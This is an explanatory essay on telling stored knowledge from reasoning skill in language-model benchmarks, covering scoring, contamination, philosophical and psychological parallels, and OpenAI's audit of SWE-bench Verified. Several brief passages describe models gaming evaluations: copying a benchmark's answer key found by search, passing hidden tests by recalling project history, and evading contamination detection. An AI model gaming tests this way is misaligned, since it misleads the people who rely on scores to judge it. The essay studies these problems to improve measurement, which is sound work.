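# Telling knowledge from skill in AI model evaluations

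## What a test score contains

People judge large language models, which are programs that take in and produce text, largely by setting them tests and counting the right answers. When a new model beats its predecessor on a test, the score alone doesn't show whether the gain came from knowledge, skill or something else. The new model may hold more facts, or it may have had access to a search engine. The test questions may have leaked onto the web and from there into its training text. Or the model may have become better at solving problems it hasn't seen before, which is how most readers interpret a rising score.

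The difference between knowledge and skill matters to anyone who uses a test score to make decisions about work that was not on the test. An insurer buying a model wants to know whether a score of 90% on exam questions will carry over to its own claims files. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a notice from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists procurement among the decisions that sound testing should inform. The carry-over is far from certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and usefulness in practice. The difference also matters to forecasters, because a trend that rests on models storing more facts may not continue in the same way as one that rests on better problem-solving. It matters for AI companies' safety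 policies too. In the system card (a report published alongside a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) explains that it tests whether a model's abilities cross certain thresholds of catastrophic risk. A model that can recite a textbook may fall on the other side of such a threshold from one that can solve problems the textbook leaves out.

### How a language model is trained

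A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network has many layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the network, much of it from the web, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's prediction of the next token. Pretraining loss measures how badly the network predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

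Training spreads facts and methods across the same weights, with no labels to tell them apart. To continue "The capital of Mongolia is" correctly, a model must have encoded a fact. To continue "17 × 6 =" correctly, it may have encoded that one product or a general way of multiplying, and either would lower the training loss.

The result is a base model, which developers put through post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which human raters or a checking program score the model's outputs and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and code because a program can often check the answer. Some developers add a phase between pretraining and post-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) calls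 midtraining. This phase usually involves more specialised material, such as code, mathematics and text laid out as instructions. A model may therefore have trained on a great many exam-like problems before anyone tests it. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and developers often connect them to tools such as a web browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computing when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining.

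A model's training text should contain nothing written after its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one set of weights. A question first written in July 2026 might still not be new to them, because stated cutoffs are imprecise. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Models overview* lists two dates for each model: a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most complete, and a "training data cutoff", which is the same or later. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these are August 2025 and January 2026. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that developers do not publish these dates as a way to keep tests clean, and that the true cutoff can be a few months after the stated one. A model's release date is a safer bound, but it fails too if the developer later adds newer information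 to the standing instructions that precede every conversation.

### How a benchmark is built and scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluator should start from what the test is supposed to measure. NAAIMES, a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, calls this the measurement construct in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its example is the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. That ability mixes knowledge and skill, because some such questions require naming an effect and others require a derivation. NAAIMES advises evaluators to measure the components of a construct separately, or at least to keep them from confounding one another. Construct validity, a term borrowed from psychology, is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant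 to measure. As *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the term, a test of "reasoning" that a model can pass by recall has low construct validity, even if it is scored carefully.

Some benchmarks are designed to test knowledge. For one part of a suite of factual tests, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, gathered questions that many users had shown an interest in, favoured the less popular topics among them, and kept those that were hard for a set of openly available models. They required every answer to be in Wikipedia. They assumed that all large models train on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer would point to a failure of recall. Half of the 2,104 questions are public, and the other half are private so that nobody can train a model on them. Such question sets also need checking. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reworks an older set of factual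 questions from OpenAI that had wrong answers in its key, near-repeats and a lopsided choice of topics.

Multiple choice is the simplest format to score, because a program compares one letter with the key, but blind guessing among four options earns about 25%. Free-form answers are harder to mark because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "253" and "two hundred and fifty-three". Evaluators often use a second language model to compare the answer with a reference or with a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. NAAIMES recommends checking this automatic judge against human markers on a sample. For programming tasks, evaluators usually run software tests that the submitted code must pass.

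A model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so the evaluator has to decide how many attempts to allow and how to combine them. A common method, pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of solving the question is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. On problems it solves one time in five, the same model will therefore average 20% with one attempt and about 89% with ten. Scores also vary by chance because a test has a limited number of questions. A score of 80 out of 100 has a standard error of about four percentage points, so another model that scores 84 may be no better.

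### Five routes to 253

If twenty-three people meet and each shakes hands once with every other person, how many handshakes take place? A model can arrive at the answer, 253, in at least five ways.

The puzzle is old, and a web page with the same wording and number may have been in the model's training text. In that case, the model can recall 253 much as a person recalls the next line of a song. Another model's training text may not have included the version with 23 people but may have included the formula n(n − 1)/2 in hundreds of textbooks. That model recalls the method and calculates 23 × 22 / 2 = 253.

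A model with a search engine needs neither memory. It can type in the puzzle, find a page that solves it and copy the number. It also needs neither if the person running the test has pasted a table of handshake totals into the prompt (the text the model receives), because it can read off the row for 23.

A model with no formula and no search engine might still work the answer out afresh, by reasoning that the first person shakes 22 hands, the second adds 21 new handshakes, the third 20, and so on down to 1, and then adding these up. It would still rely on some stored knowledge, certainly of how to add and probably a good deal about counting problems in general, but it would not have stored the answer or a ready method for this kind of question.

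Finally, suppose the test offers the options 200, 253, 300 and 500. Only 253 is not a round number, so a model that has learned how people write wrong options could choose it without reading about the handshakes. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), which proposes answer matching, a marking method that drops the options, reports that models can often answer multiple-choice items from popular benchmarks without seeing the question. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. This definition depends on the effect on the measurement, so it applies whether or not there is anything like an intention behind the shortcut. Looking things up can also count as cheating. A search that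 finds a page on combinatorics may be fair, but one that finds the benchmark's own answer key defeats the test.

### Knowledge, skill and capability

Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model has stored in its weights during training and can use without looking anything up. The name refers to the model's parameters, which are mostly weights. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, contrasts it with knowledge that reaches the model from outside while it is answering. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026) divides this outside knowledge into what the prompt provides and what a search brings in. Both kinds arrive at test time and leave the weights unchanged, so the term "retrieved knowledge" can cover both.

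A model takes a closed-book test from memory alone, while an open-book test supplies the needed information or lets the model search for it. The suite by Cheng and colleagues has closed-book factual questions and two kinds of open-book question, one with a search tool and one with a supplied document. Neither closed-book nor open-book tests measure only knowledge or only skill. The handshake puzzle is closed-book if the model has no tools, but a model can solve it by reasoning. Models can also rely on memory in open-book tests. Augenstein notes that they often ignore the text in front of them when it conflicts with what they learned in pretraining.

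Skill is the ability to solve tasks of a certain kind, including tasks whose answers were neither stored nor supplied. A skill is general if it holds across many kinds of task. In-context learning, which researchers usually trace to Brown et al. (2020), is a borderline case between skill and retrieved knowledge. A prompt might show that "bat" becomes "tab" and "net" becomes "ten", and then ask what "pots" becomes. A model that answers "stop" has picked up the task from two examples, with no change to its weights. The examples are retrieved knowledge, but the model had to work out for itself what they have in common.

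Capability, the broadest of these terms, is what a model can reliably do with its tools, by any mix of knowledge and skill. A model that correctly looks up the answer to every handshake puzzle has the capability to answer them, even if its skill at counting is poor. A test can understate capability if the prompt is clumsy or the model has too little time to reason. Evaluators use the word elicitation for their efforts to bring out a model's best performance.

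Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) also describes a milder condition called task contamination, in which the training data contain the benchmark's practice examples but not its test items. It compares a model that has seen three school arithmetic problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The next problem may take real work for the first model but be closer to muscle memory for the second, even though the problem is new to it. A human teacher would call this practice, and whether to discount it depends on what the score is for.

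### Where "memorisation" is too narrow

The same guide gives a working definition of memorisation as the capacity to reproduce or retrieve a previously seen sequence of tokens with "near token-exact fidelity", which typically survives only small changes to the wording. Memorisation in this sense can be tested for, and the definition fits the first route to 253 very well. If the party is changed to 31 people, a model that has stored only the old question and its answer will fail.

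But a model that has stored the formula n(n − 1)/2 will correctly answer 465 without having invented the formula. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the term procedural knowledge for this sort of know-how, such as a demonstration of how to reach a solution with a formula or code. A stored method works on numbers that never appeared beside it in training, so it is not token-exact and does not count as memorised under the definition, but it is still parametric knowledge. Many plain facts also fall outside the definition, since a model may be able to name the capital of Mongolia however one phrases the question.

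Nwadike and colleagues place a category called comprehension between memorisation and reasoning. It covers learned associations that hold up under paraphrase, which would include the capital of Mongolia. It fits a stored method less well, because comprehension in their sense involves no explicit step-by-step search, and a method such as long division can take dozens of steps, depending on the input. So a test that rules out token-exact recall rules out only the crudest form of stored knowledge, and a model may still pass by using a large stock of stored methods.

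They propose marking the working as well as the answer. In the handshake puzzle, a line reading "23 × 22 ÷ 2" would suggest that the model used the formula, and a column of additions would suggest a longer method. This helps, but they acknowledge that the steps a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. A model that simply remembered 253 could still write the formula above it. To check, they suggest altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Most other methods also change something, whether what the model could have stored, what it can look up, or the problem itself, and measure how far the score moves.

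## Whether knowledge and skill can be separated in principle

Suppose a test asks what fraction of a sample of caesium-137 remains after 90 years. To answer, a model must know that the half-life of caesium-137, the time in which half of any amount decays, is about 30 years. It must also reason that 90 years contains three half-lives, so ½ × ½ × ½, or one eighth, remains. The other questions ask the same thing about other radioactive substances and periods. Let k be the probability that a model knows the half-life, and s the probability that it reasons correctly. If the two are independent, meaning that the model reasons equally well whether or not it knows the half-life, its expected score is k × s.

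Model A knows nearly all the half-lives but gets half the reasoning wrong, so k is 0.9 and s is 0.5. Model B has k at 0.5 and s at 0.9. Both score 0.45, the product of k and s. More questions of the same type will not distinguish the two models, because every pair of values whose product is 0.45 fits the result equally well. From the score alone, s could be anything from 0.45 to 1.

Now the tester prints the half-life in each question. This raises k to 1 for both models, and their scores become 0.5 and 0.9. Dividing each old score by the new one recovers the original k, which is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 for Model A and 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 for Model B. A laboratory that planned to connect its model to a table of half-lives would want Model B, but it could not have known this from the original test, where both models scored 0.45. The tester needs a second score to separate the two causes, and can get it by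 changing only one of them.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. A hypothetical Model C might be trained on a lot of text about half of the substances and almost none about the rest. It can recall the half-life of every substance in the first half, and it reasons correctly about 90% of them. It can recall none of the other half-lives, and when they are supplied, it reasons correctly about only 10% of those substances. Model C therefore scores 0.45 from memory and 0.5 with the half-lives supplied, exactly like Model A. Dividing the first score by the second gives a k of 0.9, but Model C's true k is 0.5. A tester can detect this error by asking for the half-lives separately, then supplying them all and comparing the model's reasoning on the substances it could recall with its reasoning on the others. Model A would get half of each group right, while Model C would get 90% of the first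 group right and 10% of the second.

Supplying the fact can also affect how well the model reasons. Printing "half-life: 30 years" may remind a model that the problem is about repeated halving, which would raise s (skill) as well as k (knowledge). A model that has memorised the answer "one eighth" from a copy of the test can answer correctly without the fact or the reasoning.

### Philosophers' and psychologists' versions

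*Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945) describes a similar thought experiment. A clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and can recite them on demand. He may still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. In the terms of the half-life test, k has risen to 1 and s has stayed low.

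Ryle supported this with a regress argument. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion, but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the statement that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts that too, and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Adding another linking statement wouldn't help, since at some point he has to make the inference himself. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that certain things are true.

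Some philosophers, known as intellectualists, disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out their position, which Stanley and Williamson revived in 2001: to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that a beginner can learn this truth by watching a swimmer and believing the instructor, and still be unable to swim. Intellectualists often answer that the beginner must grasp the truth in a practical way, which one of them, Pavese, compares to a computer program that breaks a task into operations the machine can already carry out. Not much depends on who is right for testing, because the half-life experiment relies only on a point both sides accept, that hearing the truth stated is not enough to know how to do something.

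Psychologists divided the abilities that tests measure in people. According to *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence*, Raymond Cattell told a conference in 1941 that intelligence consists of two general factors. Fluid intelligence covers thinking and reasoning in tasks that require adapting to new circumstances. Crystallised intelligence covers accessible knowledge and the ability to acquire more of it by familiar learning strategies. New World Encyclopedia's *Raymond Cattell* quotes him describing fluid intelligence as "directable to almost any problem", whereas crystallised intelligence is tied to particular areas of skill.

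Cattell's division resembles the one between skill and knowledge, but it puts well-drilled skills on the same side as knowledge. A pupil who does long division on numbers she has never seen is showing skill, if skill means being able to solve tasks whose answers she has not stored. Cattell would class that well-drilled procedure as crystallised. A benchmark of school arithmetic could therefore measure skill but very little fluid intelligence.

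### Skill per unit of information

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure. With enough built-in rules or enough training data, a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a given task. Chollet defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

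intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p × GD / (priors + experience) ]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that the system must reach, and w is a weight for how much the task matters. The sum Σ runs over curricula, the possible courses of training that bring the system to that level, and p is the probability of each. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of an adequate solution that the best solution to the training problems leaves unexplained. It is zero if whatever worked in training will also work in the test. Priors are the share of the solution that the system had before training, and experience is the share it took in during training. Chollet measures all three shares by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result.

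Much of the separation between knowledge and skill comes from dividing by priors and experience. If two systems reach the same level on equally difficult tests, the one that used half as much relevant information has twice the ratio for that task. A lookup table scores zero however many answers it holds, because it succeeds only where generalization difficulty (GD) is zero.

No general procedure can compute algorithmic complexity, so the formula serves more as a definition than as a way to measure intelligence. Chollet therefore also built a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose puzzles are meant to require only a few priors, close to those humans are born with. This holds prior knowledge roughly constant instead of measuring it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency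 in acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of it. That seems fair, and someone choosing a model for a job may also care very little how much training its skill took.

### A machine that only remembers

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that storage alone could, in principle, produce everything a tester would take for skill. His target was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Block imagined a very large team writing out all of those in which one party's replies are sensible and recording them on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the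 conversations that begin with those three lines, and repeats the process until the hour ends. It would converse sensibly throughout, but in Block's view it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies would come from the people who wrote the tape.

Block illustrated the same point with a man who plays two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. He looks like a genius until someone learns his method. A model that finds a benchmark's answer key online and copies it looks skilled in much the same way.

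Block considered the objection that such a tape could not exist. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His main reply was that the tape only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a good reply in philosophy, but real tests are subject to physical limits. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) calculates the longest test a memorising machine could pass under the laws of physics. The limit is no more than a few seconds, according to *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post by the same author.

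The same arithmetic applies to much simpler tests, such as addition. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ways to pair two twenty-digit numbers. A model with a trillion (10¹²) weights cannot hold a table of their sums, so if it adds randomly chosen pairs correctly, it must be using a method. Behaviour alone can rule out a table of answers if the tester draws the questions from a large enough pool, but it cannot show where the method came from.

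### Where the line blurs

Knowledge and skill are hard to separate cleanly because methods, like the handshake formula, are also knowledge. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on intermediate results. Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others meets this definition. For 1071 and 462, dividing the larger by the smaller leaves a remainder of 147. Dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves nothing, so the answer is 21. Each remainder determines the next division, and the number of steps varies with the pair. Yet the method is more than two thousand years old and appears in many textbooks. A model that follows it is reasoning by this definition, but it is also recalling something it has read. Ruis and colleagues' evidence from training documents suggests that models do draw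 on stored methods when they solve mathematical problems.

In the half-life test, the tester supplied only the half-lives, so knowledge of the halving method counted towards s. Had the tester also printed "divide the time by the half-life, then halve that many times", the method would have counted towards k, and s would have measured only whether the model could carry out an instruction. k and s therefore depend on what the tester chooses to supply and are not two fixed parts of a model, so a report of either figure has to include what the tester supplied.

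A deeper objection is that storage may be part of generalising well. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studied programs that learn to sort examples into classes, such as photographs into "bird" and "bus". Each class contains a few common kinds and a long tail of rare ones. In a training set of n photographs, a species that accounts for about one photograph in n will typically turn up once or not at all. If it turns up once, and the other photographs don't reveal what it is, the program can get it right only by memorising its label. Memorising the label helps if more photographs of the species appear later, but not if the photograph was an outlier. With only one example, the program cannot tell which is the case, so it does best to memorise the label either way.

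Feldman put a price on refusing to memorise. In the simplest case:

error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples the program gets wrong)

Here τ is roughly how common a kind is likely to be, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. Feldman calculated the effect for 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples under a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n. A program that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible program, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

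The result concerns class labels, which are much simpler than the open-ended text of a language model. Experiments have since supported it for images and, in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), for language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets, and that memorising is harmful when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's idea by suggesting that memorising rare items can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

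If Feldman is even partly right, a model can answer an unseen question correctly while still relying heavily on memory. For example, a program that names a rare bird in a new photograph had not stored the answer, but it might have failed if one photograph had been left out of its training set.

Knowledge also makes further learning easier, so k and s may not stay independent over time. Cattell thought the influence ran mainly one way, with children using fluid ability to acquire crystallised knowledge. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart, and found that fluid intelligence at the start did not significantly predict gains in crystallised intelligence. On a rival account, mutualism, cognitive abilities help one another grow. *Mutualistic Coupling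 Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* argues that word knowledge and reasoning do this.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because two abilities can strengthen each other for years and still be separable when tested, as leg strength and stamina are in a runner. But if k and s strengthen each other, testers should not expect them to vary independently across models, and should be suspicious of any method that assumes they do.

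### Measuring a difference of degree

A sensible reply to all these objections is to give up the clean split and keep the measurement. Feldman's own definition of memorisation is already a matter of degree. To find how far a program has memorised one training example, train it many times with the example and many times without, and subtract the two success rates on that example:

memorisation = P(correct, trained with the example) − P(correct, trained without it)

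If a program labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 90% of the time after training without it, the photograph's score is the difference, 0.05, and the rest of the data was nearly enough to get the label right. If the second figure is 10%, the score is 0.85 and the label is mostly memorised. Feldman suggests a cut-off such as 0.5, but the definition doesn't depend on the cut-off. Retraining a large language model repeatedly to score single examples would take far too much computation, so *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* used influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

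A tester who cannot retrain the model can still measure how broad its skill is, without deciding where recall ends and skill begins, by asking questions that differ more and more from the training data. In the handshake puzzle, a model that has stored only the answer for 23 people will fail when the number changes to 31, but one that has stored the formula can still solve it. If the guests are ten couples and nobody shakes hands with their own partner, the formula gives 190, and the model has to notice that it must subtract ten. Further changes could make the formula useless. The more slowly the model's score declines over these changes, the broader its skill, and a model whose score drops sharply at the first change has a narrow skill at best.

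The distance between a test question and a model's training data is hard to define. Shared wording is an unreliable measure, because problems with hardly a word in common may be solved by the same method, and changing one word may call for a different method. Developers seldom publish their training data, so a tester usually has to guess what a model has seen. An altered question may also be harder than the original, in which case a lower score would reflect difficulty as well as distance. These are problems of measurement, and they don't undermine the distinction between knowledge and skill.

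### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They judge it by, among other things, whether a test's content covers the whole trait and whether its scores predict later performance. Two other checks are particularly well suited to telling knowledge from skill. Scores on a reasoning test should correlate with scores on other reasoning tests (convergent validity), but not too closely with scores on tests of something else, such as vocabulary (discriminant validity).

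In *Measuring what Matters* (November 2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed how well language-model benchmarks meet such standards. They began with 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024 from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model, first checked against human labels on 50 articles, then screened out those that did not fit, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts went through these, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

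Most of the articles, 78.2%, defined what they set out to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely agreed definition. In 61.2% of cases, the target was treated as a composite of several abilities, which leaves a tester with one score and two or more unknowns. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

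These figures are somewhat uncertain because the experts divided the articles among themselves, and only 46 articles had a second full review. Agreement between the two reviewers of those articles averaged 0.52, which is moderate on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without submitting them to a conference. Still, disagreements between reviewers are unlikely to account for a shortfall as large as the one in statistical testing.

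Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, as an example. Its creators attributed the difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues would have liked an estimate of how much each contributes. The problems also require arithmetic, which the creators treated as a distraction and handled by giving their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather models answer with an expression, such as 23 × 22 / 2, and the scoring program calculate the result, so that every model gets the same help. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, though contamination has probably inflated scores, and are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

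When a benchmark requires world knowledge but is not meant to measure it, they recommend testing that knowledge directly and adjusting the scores, so that a model does not lose marks for reasoning when it lacked a fact. The separate quiz on half-lives is such a test. The scores have to be adjusted question by question, because dividing one average by another would still have credited Model C with nearly twice the knowledge it had.

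## Audits and experiments on leaked test questions

To find out how much leaked test questions distort real scores, some researchers search existing models and their training text for traces of the questions. Others train their own models on a controlled amount of test questions and measure how the score changes.

### How researchers look for leaks

The most direct method is to search the training text for runs of words that also appear in the test questions. This requires access to the training text, which usually only the developer has. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates, and tasks that overlapped in meaning.

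The check on meaning is needed because a search for identical passages misses reworded questions. "Twenty-three guests each greet all the others with one handshake" shares almost no phrasing with the puzzle about 23 people, but it gives away the same answer. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, adds that test items can also enter training data through other datasets derived from a benchmark. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls training on reworded duplicates soft contamination. The resulting gains extend to other questions in the same benchmark that the model has not seen in any wording, but not to related benchmarks, a pattern the paper calls shallow generalisation. Even with the duplicated questions removed from the test, the score on the rest would therefore still overstate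 the model's wider skill.

Some benchmark authors put a canary string, a long random code, in their files so that developers can drop any document containing it from their training text. A model that can recite the code has almost certainly trained on such a document. The code doesn't keep the questions out of training text if developers don't filter for it, or if someone copies the questions to a web page without it.

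Outsiders who can't see the training text can still test whether a model has memorised the questions. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* used a method called MELD, which gives a model the first half of a test question and measures how closely its continuation matches the real second half. The median similarity for OpenAI's models was only 20% to 25%. A close match is strong evidence of memorisation, but a poor match doesn't rule out a leak, because a model may have learned the answer from a reworded copy and be unable to recite the original.

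Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a model was trained on a given text. If a model assigns a test question a much higher probability than fresh text of the same kind, the question was probably in its training data. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found this method of limited use on pretrained language models, and other work on models that complete a text word for word without having explicitly trained on it. A newer method by Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues measures how a model's confidence changes when the prompt includes other examples from the same dataset. The examples typically raise confidence on unseen datasets but may lower it on memorised ones, because they disrupt recall. None of these methods is secure against a developer who wants to hide a leak. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination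 Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found evasion "alarmingly easy" in models trained to reason at length.

Testers can also write new questions that resemble the old ones and compare the scores. A well-known early example is GSM1k, a 2024 imitation of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of a model from the French company Mistral fell by about 13% on a clean copy of GSM8K. Regular examinations supply new questions at no extra cost. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared scores on 12 sittings of each of two exams, using models with knowledge cutoffs between June 2024 and August 2025. A model that relied on leaked answers should do worse on sittings after its cutoff. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 98.9% and 100%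 on every sitting of the first exam, so any such drop was at most 1.1 percentage points.

However, the before-and-after comparison depends on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2026) found that questions written by a language model could produce a very different pattern over time from fill-in-the-blank questions lifted from the same material. It also used a language model to make a simple change to the questions in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which models had done worse on questions from after their cutoffs. When the same models were tested on the changed questions, the drop disappeared. So if a language model wrote the questions, a steady score is weak evidence that nothing leaked.

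When developers keep their training data secret, doubts can remain even about a perfect score. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, Huang (2026) ran an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview five times on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, and it earned full marks each time. But Google released the model after the contest, so the problems could have been in its training data, and Huang advises caution. The model's work before the test suggests some skill, however. Huang had it review the problems and official solutions, and it found several errors that Huang could not find mentioned online. One was a miscalculation in an official solution, which a model that had only memorised the solution would probably have repeated.

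### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well models repair software. Each task comes from an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before a human programmer fixed the issue, and has to write its own fix. The fix is then run against tests that the model never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others check that nothing else has broken. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many unfair tests and vague descriptions. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 as the "Verified" set.

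By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the cause was the models or the tasks. It picked out the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). That percentage applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of all 500, and nobody audited the other 362.

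In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, the tests for a task from Pylint, a code-checking program, import a function by the name `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a working fix that gives the function a different name will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, came from a change that had fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one. A further 5.1% had other problems.

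Flaws like these are separate from contamination. They mostly lower scores, because over-strict tests fail correct fixes, whereas leaks raise them. The two interact when a model passes an unfair test because it remembers what the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django, and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model knew Django's release notes, which are public. A programmer who followed Django closely might remember the same thing, and an employer might value that knowledge. Still, the model passed by knowing one project's history, which is a poor guide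 to how well it would fix a bug in software it had never seen.

OpenAI then tested more broadly whether models had memorized the tasks. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the identifier, description, human-written fix and tests, and 15 turns to get details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

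The published examples vary in strength. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word from the astronomy library Astropy. But the fix had deleted those lines, so the model could have learned them from Astropy's earlier public code without seeing the fix. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that a fix had added to Django, but that condition follows almost directly from the hint it received ("shouldn't make a database query when username is None"). The Gemini 3 Flash example is much stronger. Given only the identifier of a Django task, the model produced details of the description, the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change.

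The audit shows that the models had seen some of the test, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered or how much this raised its score. OpenAI judged the benchmark beyond repair for leading models and stopped reporting scores on it. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its probes had found fewer and milder signs of memory and no complete fix recited word for word. It also urged benchmark authors to password-protect their files and developers to filter strictly for canary strings.

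### The trouble with its successor

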